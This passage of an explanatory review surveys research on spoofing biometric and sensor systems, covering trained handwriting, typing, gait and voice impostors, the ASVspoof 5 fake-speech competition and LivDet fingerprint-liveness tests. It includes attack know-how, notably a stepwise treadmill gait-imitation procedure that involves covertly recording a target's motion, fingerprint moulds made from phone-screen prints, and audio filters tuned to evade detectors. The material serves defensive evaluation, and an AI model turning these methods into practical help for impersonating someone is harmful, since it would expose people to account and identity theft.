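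The researchers trained one robot on 80 disturbed recordings and another on 120 ordinary ones, a similar amount of data (96,000 and 90,000 video frames). Both robots did well when the fruit was near the centre of a table of standard height. When the fruit could be anywhere on the table, the robot trained on disturbed recordings succeeded in all ten trials of each task, while the other failed every time. When somebody moved objects during the test, the first robot succeeded 88 percent of the time and the second never did.

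Such extreme differences suggest that variation in fruit position and table height also contributed. The disturbed recordings varied both, whereas the ordinary recordings all had the fruit near the centre and the table at one height. A third set, with varied positions and heights but nobody interfering, would show how much the disturbance itself contributed. The comparison also understates the work needed for the disturbed set, because it counts elapsed time. Collection and labeling took about 70 minutes for either set, but if the second person was present throughout, the disturbed set needed about 1.8 times as many hours of work. The disturbed data probably still produces better results for the same amount of work, since a robot trained on only a fifth of it succeeded in 65 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent for the robot trained on all the ordinary data.

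None of these studies involves a person deceiving a sensor, and nobody seems to have run a matched comparison of this kind for motion sensors. Some lessons from text should still apply. People paid for fooling a phone will also concentrate on its weaknesses, so a team that keeps only their successes risks a training set full of peculiar movements. The team can record failed fakes at no extra cost, and Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest keeping them.

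The number of rounds that help is harder to carry over to sensing. A phone classifier that only has to separate sitting from walking has a narrow task, closer to Wallace and colleagues' ten passages than to general question answering, which is a hopeful sign. The comparison no longer holds if the same phone has to recognise thirty activities in pockets, bags and hands.

Ordinary data will probably help less with sensors than with text. People who write offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier still produce some difficult ones by chance, but people who are actually walking almost never produce sensor data that resembles a shaken phone's. Deceptive data could therefore have a larger advantage over honest data than it did in the text studies. The advantage of repeated rounds over a single batch of fakes remains unknown.

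Attack times transfer even less well from text to motion sensing. A writer can change one word, see the new score and later submit exactly the same text again. Nobody can repeat a movement that precisely, so a trick that works once on a motion sensor may fail the next time. Movements are easier to label, though, which removes one of the main difficulties in collecting adversarial text.

A direct test for phones would need three training sets of equal size: one with only honest movements, one that mixes in fakes from people who hear no beep, and one that mixes in fakes from people trying to beat a classifier that changes after every round. New participants would attack the three resulting classifiers without knowing which was which, as Redwood's contractors did. At the $2 per successful trial that Saeb and colleagues paid, the rewards would cost little.

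## Studies of trained impostors: signatures, typing, gait and voice

To unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's gait, a thief has to imitate that particular person's walk, whereas someone faking exercise for credit can use any convincing walk. Researchers have studied people who try to imitate another person's handwriting, typing, walk or voice. The results depend heavily on who the imitators are and what help they get.

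### How software recognises a person by behaviour

Behavioural biometrics are measurable habits, such as the rhythm of someone's typing. An account owner enrols by giving several samples. The software stores a summary of them, called a template, and compares every later sample with it.

Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti, in *Biometric Authentication Revisited*, a 2006 study of handwriting, tested a system of this kind. People wrote a short phrase on a pen tablet, which recorded the pen's position over time and whether it touched the surface. The software turned each recording into 36 features, 15 describing the shape of the writing and 21 its timing. For each feature, the template held a range of accepted values:

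from *l* − *eD* to *h* + *eD*, where *D* = *h* − *l* + 1

Here *l* and *h* are the lowest and highest values in the owner's samples, and *e* is a tolerance. Suppose an owner takes between 200 and 219 hundredths of a second to write the phrase, and the tolerance is 0.1. Then *D* is 20, and the system accepts times from 198 to 221. The system accepts the writing if no more than, say, four features fall outside their ranges.

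Researchers usually estimate the false accept rate of a handwriting verification system with zero-effort impostors, by checking how often it mistakes other participants' natural writing of the same phrase for the owner's. But a feature can differ a lot between people and still be easy to copy. Writing size, for instance, varies from person to person, but anyone who has seen the original can match it.

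### Nine forgers with two hours of training

Ballard and colleagues collected 11,038 handwriting samples from 50 people. Each person first wrote five two-word phrases ten times each. About two weeks later, they made two sets of 17 forgeries, the first from a still image of the target's writing and the second after watching the strokes appear in real time. The researchers rewarded the most consistent writers and the best and most dedicated forgers.

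The researchers picked nine people who had shown some talent for forgery, three each for cursive, block and mixed writing. They learned what kinds of features handwriting systems measure, and each forged 15 samples in the style that suited them. Sixty percent of the forgeries imitated the ten people whose writing was easiest to forge. The forgers could replay the original writing, save several attempts, compare them with the original and submit the best. The session took about two hours.

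| Attack | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Other people's natural writing | 5.5% |
| Forgeries from a still image | 6.0% |
| Forgeries after watching the strokes | 7.9% |
| Forgeries by the nine trained people | 20.6% |
| Forgeries by software | 27.4% |

The equal error rate was almost four times as high against trained forgers as in the usual test. Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose later wrote in *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security* (2007) that assuming forgers are barely motivated is too optimistic, and even dangerous.

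Just showing forgers the target's writing made little difference. At some thresholds, their forgeries did worse than the natural writing of people with a similar style, probably because concentrating on copying made the forgers' writing less natural.

The choice of easy targets explains very little of the jump to 20.6 percent, since the rate was still 20.0 percent with the same mix of targets as in the earlier round. The same nine people had also improved since that round, so talent alone doesn't explain the jump. At a fixed threshold, their false accept rate rose by 47 percentage points for mixed writing, 34 for block writing and 18 for cursive.

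Ballard and colleagues did not retrain the system on the nine forgers' work, but they had used earlier forgeries to choose its features. They started with 144 candidates and gave each a quality score:

*Q* = (*a* − *r* + 1) / 2

In this formula, *a* is the share of forgeries that fell outside the target's range for the feature, and *r* is the share of the owners' own samples that did. If 70 percent of forgeries and 10 percent of genuine samples fall outside the range, the feature scores 0.8. The researchers kept high-scoring features and removed those that owners often missed or that repeated other features.

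In a limited sense, the system had therefore already learned from deception. It used features that were hard for ordinary participants to forge, but nine better forgers raised the equal error rate from 7.9 to 20.6 percent. The 7.9 percent is probably a little too low, since the forgeries used to measure it also helped to select the features. The study didn't test features chosen from honest writing alone, so it can't show how much the earlier forgeries helped.

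The software did even better than the trained forgers. It took short pieces, mostly one or two letters long, from other phrases the target had written and joined them together. It copied the spacing, pauses and connections between letters from people with a similar style. On average it used fewer than seven of the target's samples, none of which contained the phrase being forged. In *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics*, Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose instead used only still images of the target's writing and took typical pen movements from the general population. These forgeries were nearly as effective as those by skilled human forgers.

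### Training on forgeries of other people's signatures

A bank can't collect forgeries of every customer's signature. *Learning Features for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2017) investigated whether forgeries of some people's signatures could help a network detect forgeries of other people's. It used skilled forgeries, made by people who had studied and often practised the signature they were copying. The signatures were scanned images with no record of timing, so the network had to rely on visible signs such as limp or uneven pen strokes.

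They first trained a neural network on the signatures of 531 people, including forgeries. For each image, the network estimated which of the 531 people the signature belonged to and, separately, whether it was a forgery. The loss for one image was

*L* = (1 − *f*)(1 − *λ*)*L*₁ + *λL*₂

Here *f* is 1 for a forgery and 0 for a genuine signature. *L*₁ is the loss for naming the wrong signer, and *L*₂ is the loss for confusing forged and genuine signatures. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The factor (1 − *f*) removes the *L*₁ term for forgeries, so the network is not penalised for failing to recognise whose signature the forger was copying.

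The weight *λ* sets the balance between naming the signer and detecting forgery, and the main results come from a network with *λ* = 0.999. Random guessing would give a loss of about 6.27 on the first task and 0.69 on the second. After weighting, these become about 0.006 and 0.69, so training concentrated almost entirely on detecting forgeries.

For each new customer, the researchers then used the network to turn signatures into features and trained a small classifier on those features. The classifier learned from a few of the customer's genuine signatures and many genuine signatures of other people, but no forgeries of the customer's signature. The final test included skilled forgeries of that signature. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with a network trained only to tell the 531 signers apart by their genuine signatures.

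Both networks learned from GPDS, a collection of 24 genuine signatures and 30 skilled forgeries for each of 881 people. The table gives equal error rates for people whose signatures were not used in training.

| Test collection | People tested | Genuine signatures per customer | Network trained without forgeries | Network trained with forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPDS, smaller test | 160 | 12 | 2.63% | 1.72% |
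| GPDS, larger test | 300 | 12 | 3.15% | 1.69% |
| MCYT | 75 | 10 | 2.87% | 3.00% |
| CEDAR | 55 | 12 | 4.76% | 4.63% |
| PUC-PR (Brazil) | 60 | 30 | 2.01% | 3.44% |

Within GPDS, training on forgeries cut the error rate by a third to a half, even though the system had no forgeries of these customers' signatures. In two other collections it made no significant difference, and in the Brazilian collection it worsened the results. Hafemann and colleagues suggest that the network had specialised in features of the GPDS forgeries, which could depend on the pens or on the forgers' instructions.

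This happened even though 1,920 people had contributed forgeries to GPDS, so a large number of forgers doesn't guarantee variety if they all work under the same conditions. The researchers also divided the collection by signer, not by forger. Each forger made an average of about 14 forgeries, so one forger's work may appear in both the training and the test data.

When the network was used directly to detect forgeries, it misclassified 2.2 percent of signatures from people in its training data and 14.4 percent of signatures from new people. It had therefore learned about forgery in a way that was partly tied to particular signatures, and it worked much better as a source of features than as a detector.

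The network trained on forgeries was also trained on more than twice as many images, and the study did not include a control network trained on an equal number of extra genuine signatures. However, the extra images did not always lower the error rate. In a preliminary test, the equal error rate rose from 3.1 to 4.1 percent when the researchers treated each person's forgeries as coming from an additional signer. With the separate forgery output, it fell to 1.0 percent.

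A bank should expect higher error rates than those in the table, which were calculated with the best threshold for each customer. Finding that threshold requires forgeries of the customer's signature. With a single threshold for all customers, the 1.72 percent error rate rose to 3.61 percent. The forgeries also came from an existing collection, so nobody had tried to fool the new network.

### Typing with a score on the screen

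Feedback from the system under attack can help a forger. *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy* reports that forgers who saw a commercial system's match score got better at copying simple signatures. Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013), in *I can be You*, gave 84 people much more detailed feedback as they imitated how someone else typed a password.

The system measured how long the typist held each key and how much time passed between one key press and the next. For an eight-character password, this gives 15 timings. The system compared them with the owner's usual typing:

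distance = the sum over all timings of |*t* − *m*| / *d*

Here *t* is the new timing, *m* is the owner's average and *d* is how far the owner typically deviates from it. Suppose an imitator holds each of two keys 20 milliseconds too long. If the owner's timing usually varies by 5 milliseconds on the first key and 20 on the second, the first error adds 4 to the distance and the second adds 1. An imitator who knows only the averages can't tell that the first error matters more.

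Each participant first typed a password 200 times in their own way. A week later, they tried to imitate the typing of one of ten people. A program scored each attempt from 0 to 100, compared every timing with the target's and marked the largest errors in red. The researchers invited the 14 most promising imitators back for two more sessions. In the last one, the program also used the target's typical deviations, and the imitators could earn a bonus.

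| Session | Impostors | Time | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal typing | 84 | 200 entries | 24% (easy password), 20% (hard password) |
| First imitation session | 84 | 30–45 minutes | 63% (easy), 42% (hard) |
| Second session | 14 | 20 minutes | 84% |
| Last session, with full information | 14 | up to 2 hours | 99% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the first session because it includes all the normal typing entries but only each person's best 20 consecutive imitation attempts. When all attempts count, the rate rose from 24 to 47 percent for the easy password and from 20 to 29 percent for the hard one, though the increase for the hard one could be due to chance. The best attempts are still relevant to security, because an attacker can practise in private until the imitation is good enough.

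The 99 percent figure comes from the most promising sixth of the participants, who had several sessions and detailed knowledge of the target. A typical thief would do worse. But the system was weak even against impostors without training. One person typed so much like their target that the system accepted over 80 percent of their normal entries.

Tey and colleagues didn't retrain the system on the imitations, but they did examine the effect of a stricter threshold for one victim. The equal error rate was 20 percent against ordinary impostors and 70 percent against two trained imitators. At the threshold for the 70 percent rate, the system would reject 70 percent of the owner's entries and accept 70 percent of the imitations, so the imitators had evidently come closer to the owner's average than the owner usually did.

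No threshold on the distance can solve this problem, but retraining might. Imitation training also made people's typing more regular, and a classifier trained on their attempts could learn to treat unusually regular typing as suspicious. Imitators who noticed this could add some variation, so the developers would need at least one more round to see whether the improvement lasted.

### Copying a walk one instruction at a time

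Most early attempts to imitate a person's gait failed, even after long training. Kumar, Isik and Phoha (2020), in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)*, describe an experiment by Mjaaland and colleagues in which six people spent five sessions of about an hour learning one target's walk. They studied videos and distance scores and walked behind the target, but none succeeded. A seventh person practised for about 60 hours over six weeks, with inconclusive results. *The Plateau* (2010) reports that imitators could adopt simple details, but that changing several at once tended to make their walk uneven and mechanical. In a 2017 study by Muaaz and Mayrhofer, five people trained in mimicking body language also failed, despite live feedback.

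In 2015, Kumar, Phoha and Jain succeeded with one imitator and an ordinary treadmill. They concentrated on matching the sensor data, whether or not the two walks looked alike:

1. Record how the imitator's sensor data change with speed, step length, step width and thigh lift.
2. Obtain motion data from the target, for instance through a shopping app that secretly records them.
3. Start with the settings that brought the imitator closest to the target.
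4. Compare five features. A feature passes if more than 70 percent of the imitator's values fall within the target's range.
5. If a feature fails, tell the imitator what to change, such as walking faster, and repeat until all five pass.

The average false accept rate over 18 targets rose from 5.7 percent for ordinary impostors to 38.3 percent for the imitator. Mjaaland's imitators had complained that they couldn't concentrate on several aspects of a walk at once. In this study, the treadmill controlled the speed and the imitator followed instructions on what to adjust next, which probably made the task much easier.

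Kumar and colleagues later tested the same recordings against systems that used up to four sensors, six types of classifier and a different selection of features for each owner. On average, these systems accepted 4 percent of ordinary impostors' samples and 26 percent of the imitator's. The newer designs seem more resistant, but the imitator had trained to match the features in the older experiment, and one who trained against the new systems might do better.

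A developer relying on the usual test would also have chosen the wrong classifier. The *k*-nearest-neighbours method, which compares a new sample with the most similar stored ones, had the lowest average error on ordinary impostors and owners, at 3 percent. But it accepted 41 percent of the imitations, more than any other method, while three of the others accepted about 21 percent.

The researchers trained the classifiers only on natural walks and used the imitations only for testing. With one imitator, they could not have tested whether training on some people's imitations helps against other imitators.

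Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023), in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, replaced most of the impostor training with a search. Nine people of different builds produced 178 walking patterns by combining different speeds, step lengths, step widths and thigh lifts. For each of 55 targets, the attack used the closest pattern in this "dictionary". False accept rates rose from 6–14 percent to 32–40 percent, depending on the type of system. The walkers got no feedback on how well they matched a target, and the systems were again not trained on the attacks.

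The test of the dictionary method used recordings, so the method assumes that a walker can reproduce a recorded pattern on demand. If walkers can do this, a larger group of them could supply close matches for more people without anyone learning a new gait. In *One Cycle Attack*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2021) used software to group similar gait cycles and generate attacks, which compromised between 20 and 80 percent of users within five attempts. As a defence, they propose checking several cycles instead of one.

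### Choosing a similar voice

For *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019), Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues recruited six people without training in mimicry and used a publicly available speaker-verification system to compare their voices with those of 7,365 celebrities. Each person then imitated celebrities whose voices the system ranked as closest to their own, most distant and in the middle, plus some well-known people. They could listen to the target as often as they liked but got no score or other feedback. The researchers tested the imitations on a different system.

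The celebrities the first system ranked as close also scored higher on the second, so an attacker can use one system to find promising targets for another. Imitating the closest targets lowered the average score by 5.2 points, perhaps because people exaggerated features that were already similar. Imitation raised the average score by 9.2 points for the middle group and 6.1 for the most distant one, but all the attackers' scores stayed far below those of the real speakers. Kinnunen, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?*, had already reported that these mimics failed to fool the second system.

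This was a weak attack by design. The speakers had no professional experience, four of the six did not know the purpose of the study, and they received cinema and coffee tickets rather than a reward for beating the system. Vestman and colleagues conclude only that untrained impersonators pose little threat. They also describe an earlier study in which professional imitators did no better than amateurs when the target's voice was very similar to their own, but did better when it was less similar. They cite another study in which selected and trained attackers often defeated a touch-screen system that recognised owners by their touch.

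Vestman and colleagues did not retrain the second system on the imitations, and too few attacks succeeded to have provided much useful training data. Human mimicry could be harder to detect than the synthetic or replayed speech used in most tests of voice systems, because a live voice contains no traces of audio processing.

### Finding attackers who are good enough to learn from

A classifier can learn only from the differences between genuine samples and the imitations in its training data. Unskilled imitators often leave obvious signs, such as limp pen strokes or a mechanical walk. A system trained only on their attempts may learn to recognise clumsiness. Its success rate may then rise, but it may not be much safer against a practised impostor.

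A small team of testers may not include any talented imitators. If one person in ten has the talent, the probability that a random group of *n* people contains none is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 percent for five people and 4 percent for thirty. It is therefore better to give many people a short trial and then spend most of the budget on the best imitators, as Ballard et al. and Tey et al. did.

Those people then need useful information. Mjaaland's seventh imitator practiced for 60 hours without a clear success, while Ballard and colleagues' forgers improved greatly in two hours. Once the feedback is good, more time helps some people. Nine of the 14 typists in the last session reached their best performance within 20 minutes, but two needed almost two hours, so a fixed half-hour session would have missed their best performance.

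None of these studies ran the full collect-and-retrain loop. Hafemann and colleagues trained on forgeries but had no forgers to attack the trained system, while the typing and gait studies had successful imitators but never trained on their attempts. A team could combine the two approaches by letting its best imitators practise against each retrained version. The final test should use new targets and new imitators, preferably imitators whom another group has recruited and trained, because the benefit of training on the GPDS forgeries disappeared on forgeries from another collection.

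## Shared spoofing datasets and blind tests: faces, fingerprints and synthetic speech

Few developers can recruit talented forgers for every system they build, so researchers pool their fakes in shared datasets. These contain genuine recordings alongside presentation attacks or synthetic voices, all correctly labelled. Competition organisers use them for blind tests, giving developers some kinds of fake to train on and scoring the finished detectors on other kinds they held back. Unlike Saeb and colleagues' experiment, a blind test can therefore measure how well a detector detects unseen kinds of attack.

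How a team makes its fakes depends on the sensor. For faces, it prints photographs, plays videos on a screen in front of the camera, or builds masks. For fingerprints, it makes a mould of a finger and casts a copy in latex, glue or silicone. For voices, it replays recordings or uses software. Text-to-speech programs read text aloud in the target's voice, and voice conversion programs make a recording of someone else sound like the target. Some of these programs need only a few seconds of the target's speech.

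NIST has run a blind test of software that detects fake faces. In the 2023 results, some programs were good at detecting particular kinds of fake, but none could detect them all. The speech and fingerprint competitions have run for longer, and their organisers have changed the fakes from one edition to the next.

### How the organisers built ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of competitions in detecting fake speech that began in 2015. The fifth edition took place in 2024, and its organisers describe it in three papers with the main title *ASVspoof 5*. Wang, Delgado and colleagues list every team's scores in the first (2024), explain how they made the dataset in the second (2025) and analyse the results in the third (2026).

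Earlier editions used about 100 speakers, mostly recorded in one very quiet room. For the new dataset, the organisers used audiobook recordings that about 2,000 volunteers had made at home or in an office with their own equipment. Specialists in speech synthesis then contributed fake speech generated by 32 attack algorithms.

| Part of the dataset | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Attack algorithms |
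|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Final test | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

Developers train a detector on the first part and use the second to choose between versions of it. No speaker or algorithm appears in more than one part, so a detector can't succeed by memorizing particular speakers or algorithms.

However, some of the unseen attacks closely resembled attacks in the development set. Two of the text-to-speech systems in the final test differed from earlier ones mainly in the last component, which produces the audible waveform. Another was a more sophisticated version of an attack that splices together pieces of real speech. Teams could therefore choose detectors that did well against similar fakes, which they could not do for a completely new method.

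To make the fakes more realistic, the organisers let contributors practise against several stand-in detectors trained on the fakes in the training set. A real attacker seldom has the defender's detector but can often get a similar one. Contributors uploaded up to 500 new fakes at a time, received the error rates, adjusted their software and tried again. The organisers did not retrain the stand-ins between rounds, so this was only the attacker's half of a collect-and-retrain loop.

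According to the organisers, contributors made only modest use of the stand-in detectors to tune their attacks, probably because of the cost. It is also hard to know how to change a program designed to produce good-sounding speech so that it fools a detector. Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper shows rising error rates for three of the five contributors. Only one of these three chose the version of their software that best fooled the stand-ins, and that attack went into the development set. The other two tried to fool a speaker-verification system, which checks a speaker's identity.

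Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test target the defences more directly, by applying a filter that slightly alters the sound of a finished fake. One type of filter, Malafide, is tuned to raise the fake's score on a stand-in detector. The other, Malacopula, makes the fake a closer match to the target's voice as measured by a speaker-verification system. One of the seven attacks combines both.

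The effect on older detectors was dramatic. AASIST, which had done well on earlier ASVspoof datasets, had an equal error rate of 16.4 percent on fakes from one text-to-speech system. With the Malafide filter, the rate rose to 50.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. The organisers had fitted the filter to a detector of the same design, but it also worked against a related one, RawNet2, whose rate rose from 22.6 to 57.6 percent. (A rate above 50 percent means that the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech.)

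A much simpler attack in the development set was even better at fooling both detectors, which had an equal error rate of about 79 percent on it. The attack joins short pieces of the target's real recordings, choosing at random where several would fit. But the resulting fakes sounded so bad that a program designed only to estimate audio quality could separate them from genuine speech with an error rate of 1.8 percent.

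The detectors had evidently not learned to recognize poor speech in general. They may have failed on spliced speech partly because it has no traces of HiFi-GAN, the program that all eight algorithms in the training set used to generate the final waveform. But the detectors also missed many fakes that did use HiFi-GAN.

### What the teams achieved

The competition had a closed category, in which teams could train their detectors only on the supplied data, and an open category, in which they could also use outside data and pretrained models. Fifty-three teams took part. The best closed entry had an equal error rate of 8.6 percent and the best open entry had 2.6 percent. AASIST, the stronger of the organisers' two baselines, had 29.1 percent.

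Most of the best open entries used speech models that other researchers had trained on huge collections of genuine speech. The team that won the open category had an error rate of 14.3 percent in the closed one, and another team's rate fell from 26.2 percent in the closed category to 3.4 percent in the open one. These teams also changed other parts of their systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained models. Still, it suggests that a detector can become much better at recognising unseen fakes by learning more about genuine speech, which costs far less to collect than fakes.

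The organisers ranked the entries by a cost that gives different weights to the two kinds of error:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech refused) + (share of fakes accepted)

They assumed that one recording in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as harmful as refusing a genuine speaker. The share of genuine speech refused is therefore multiplied by (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9 and added to the share of fakes accepted to give the cost. A detector that refuses 5 percent of genuine speech and accepts 10 percent of fakes has a cost of 0.195, and one that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The lowest cost was 0.24 in the closed category and 0.075 in the open one.

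These figures use the best possible threshold for each detector, which the organisers could find only because they knew the right answers. The organisers also calculated the cost at a threshold of −0.64, fixed in advance. The winner of the open category gave scores between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it accepted every fake and had a cost of 1.0.

This is partly a matter of format, because the rules encouraged but did not require teams to put their scores on the scale that the threshold assumed. A simple conversion greatly improved the winner's result. The third-place team had converted its scores before submitting them, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138 at the fixed threshold. A company that installs a detector has to choose a threshold without knowing what attackers will send, so 0.138 is closer to what it could expect.

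The test was also not completely blind. In the first phase, teams could submit up to four times a day and see their scores on a subset of the final test data. This let them keep changes that helped against the unseen attacks, even without hearing the recordings or knowing how the organisers had made them. In the final phase, each team could submit only once.

A competition with a stricter separation can produce worse results. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), which describes a team's entry in the WildSpoof challenge, reports notably worse performance on the final set than on the earlier evaluation set. The team suggests that the final set was harder or contained unfamiliar conditions, but could not check because the organisers had not yet released the labels.

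### Filters, old methods and neural compression

In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues break down detection costs by attack for the better-performing half of the entries. In the closed category, adding the Malafide filter to a text-to-speech system raised the typical cost substantially. Malacopula harmed detection less, as expected of a filter built to fool speaker verification, and the top entry even did better on two of the attacks that used it. In the open category, costs were much lower for every kind of attack, but still generally higher for the filtered fakes than for the others.

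The hardest attack to detect in the closed category was MaryTTS, an old system that joins pieces of real speech. In the open category, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a pre-trained system that anyone can download. The typical cost for YourTTS was 0.33, more than four times the winner's overall cost. Defenders therefore can't predict how hard a fake will be to detect from how advanced it is, and a good result against the newest software doesn't guarantee protection against older software.

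The organisers also compressed many of the test recordings, as phone networks and websites do. The most damaging method was Encodec, which uses one neural network to compress the sound and another to rebuild it. On these recordings, the best entry in the closed category had a cost of 0.35 and the runner-up 0.55. In the open category, the top three stayed below 0.2, but the median for the better half of entries was 0.26.

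Encodec is particularly troublesome because it affects genuine speech too. Its neural network generates the waveform of every compressed recording, whether or not the person spoke the words, so a detector that looks for traces of neural generation will find them in both genuine and fake speech. Wang and colleagues conclude that such traces may no longer be a reliable sign of fakery, and some participants asked what should count as fake speech. If phones and calling apps adopt neural compression, genuine and fake speech will overlap more, and adding more fakes to the training data may not help much.

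### When a detector learns how the dataset was made

A detector can do well on a test for reasons unrelated to fakery. Suppose a team films volunteers' faces in an office and its masks in a laboratory. A network trained on these videos might learn to recognise the laboratory wall. It would score almost perfectly on more videos from the same two rooms but fail at an airport. This is called shortcut learning. The model relies on a clue that separates the two classes in the dataset but has no connection with what the developers want it to detect.

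Wang and colleagues found several such clues while preparing ASVspoof 5. Two of the three attack programs they examined in detail always scaled their output so that its loudest point reached the maximum level. Measuring that peak alone would have distinguished these fakes from genuine recordings with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The third program left shorter silences than people do, and the length of the opening silence alone distinguished its fakes from genuine speech with an error rate of 24 percent. An attacker could remove either clue with ordinary audio software.

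The organisers therefore processed genuine and fake recordings in the same way:

1. Scale each recording so that its loudest point has the same level.
2. Cut the silence at the beginning and end at random points.
3. Keep a continuous stretch of random length, between 4 and 10 seconds.

Afterwards, most of the clues they had identified were nearly useless. The length of the closing silence still separated fakes from genuine speech, but with an error rate of about 41 percent, slightly better than the 50 percent of random guessing. The organisers applied these steps to the development and test sets but deliberately left the training set unchanged. A detector that learns a shortcut in training will therefore lose accuracy on the test set, and its developers can notice this on the development set.

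This works only for clues that somebody has thought of. Tests on different collections can reveal others, as they did for Hafemann and colleagues' signature network.

### Testing on somebody else's dataset

After the competition, the organisers invited the five best teams in the open category to test their detectors on older datasets, and four agreed. The tests used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each dataset. The columns give the equal error rates of the four detectors, identified by team number.

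| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians online) | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

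With one exception, the error rates were at least twice as high on the other datasets as on ASVspoof 5, and in the worst case six times as high. The fakes from 2015 were nine years old when the teams built these detectors, so new technology can't explain the errors. The detectors were trained on audiobooks recorded at home, whereas the genuine speech in the older ASVspoof sets came mostly from a very quiet room, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar genuine recordings instead of convincing fakes. The error rates also assume an ideal threshold for each detector on each dataset. A single fixed threshold would probably give worse results.

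Wang and colleagues also trained one detector on different combinations of datasets and tested it on 14 collections. Trained on ASVspoof 5 alone, it had an equal error rate of 15.2 percent across all the recordings combined. Adding the 2015 data lowered this to 12.7 percent, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.1 percent, so more fakes do not always help, even when they are correctly labelled. The paper also describes how other researchers removed redundant and unreliable examples from a training set. Their detectors did at least as well as ones trained on everything and were better at recognising unseen attacks.

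The best detectors have since become much better at ASVspoof 5. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.6 percent, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 0.5 percent on the easiest to 7.7 percent on YourTTS. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a system that still confused some filtered fakes and MaryTTS recordings with genuine speech.

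In November 2026, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reported an error rate more than 18 times lower than the best in the competition, which puts it below 0.15 percent. The detector caught at least 99.9 percent of the fakes for 15 of the 16 attacks, including both kinds of filter. This is a large improvement, but the test wasn't blind, because the organisers had already published the whole dataset. The result shows that the recordings contain enough information to identify almost every fake. It doesn't show how well the detector would do against attacks made after its release.

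### Fingerprints in unfamiliar materials

LivDet is a competition in fingerprint liveness detection (telling a living finger from a copy) that has run since 2009, usually every two years. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2016) reports that accuracy rose from about 70 percent in 2011 to 90 percent in 2015. The best result in 2017 was about 95 percent, according to *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017* (2018). The organisers used different fakes and scanners over the years, so these figures don't measure progress on a constant task.

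Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, made the test harder in two ways. The training fakes were made of latex and one other material, while the test fakes were made of five different materials. People cooperated with the researchers to make the moulds for all the training fakes, but for half of the test fakes the researchers made the mould from a photograph of a print left on a phone screen, a method called ScreenSpoof.

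Both halves of the test used the same materials in the same quantities on the same two scanners, so the difference in their results shows fairly directly how much the new way of making the mould mattered. The table gives the share of fakes that each of four detectors, out of the ten in the main challenge, accepted as living fingers.

| Detector | Green Bit scanner, cooperative mould | Green Bit scanner, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog scanner, cooperative mould | Dermalog scanner, ScreenSpoof |
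|---|---|---|---|---|
| LivDet21DanC1 | 25.4% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 31.6% |
| LivDet21CanC1 | 30.0% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 59.1% |
| JLWLivDetW | 8.2% | 54.4% | 2.8% | 40.2% |
| ALD_C | 31.8% | 83.3% | 4.7% | 60.1% |

All ten detectors accepted more fakes on the Dermalog scanner when the mould came from a phone screen, and seven did so on the Green Bit scanner. A detector could thus resist new materials almost perfectly and still fail against a new way of making the mould. The two top-ranked detectors came from Dermalog, which had trained them on additional data. They accepted almost none of the cooperative fakes on the company's own scanner but more than a quarter of those on the Green Bit scanner.

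Each of the four detectors rejected fewer than 2 percent of live fingers, so they erred mainly by accepting fakes. A complete fingerprint system also checks whether the print matches the owner's, and a poor copy may fail that check. On the Green Bit scanner, LivDet21DanC1 classified 25.4 percent of the cooperative fakes as live, but the complete system accepted only 11.1 percent.

Casula and colleagues also tested how much familiarity with the people or the materials helps. Using features extracted by several detectors, they trained a simple classifier on some of the people in the test set and tested it on the others, so the training data included all the materials. Average accuracy was higher than in the main test. It was also higher than in the main test when the training data included the same people but not all the materials. A dataset with the same volunteers in training and testing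 will therefore make a detector look better at recognising new materials than it really is.

The organisers have since given developers less and less to train on. *LivDet2023* (2023) supplied only genuine fingerprints and did not disclose which sensors had produced some of them. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the 2025 edition received no training data and had to choose their own. The University of Cagliari, which made many of the fakes from consenting volunteers' prints, does not plan to release the 2025 test data, so future developers can't train on it.

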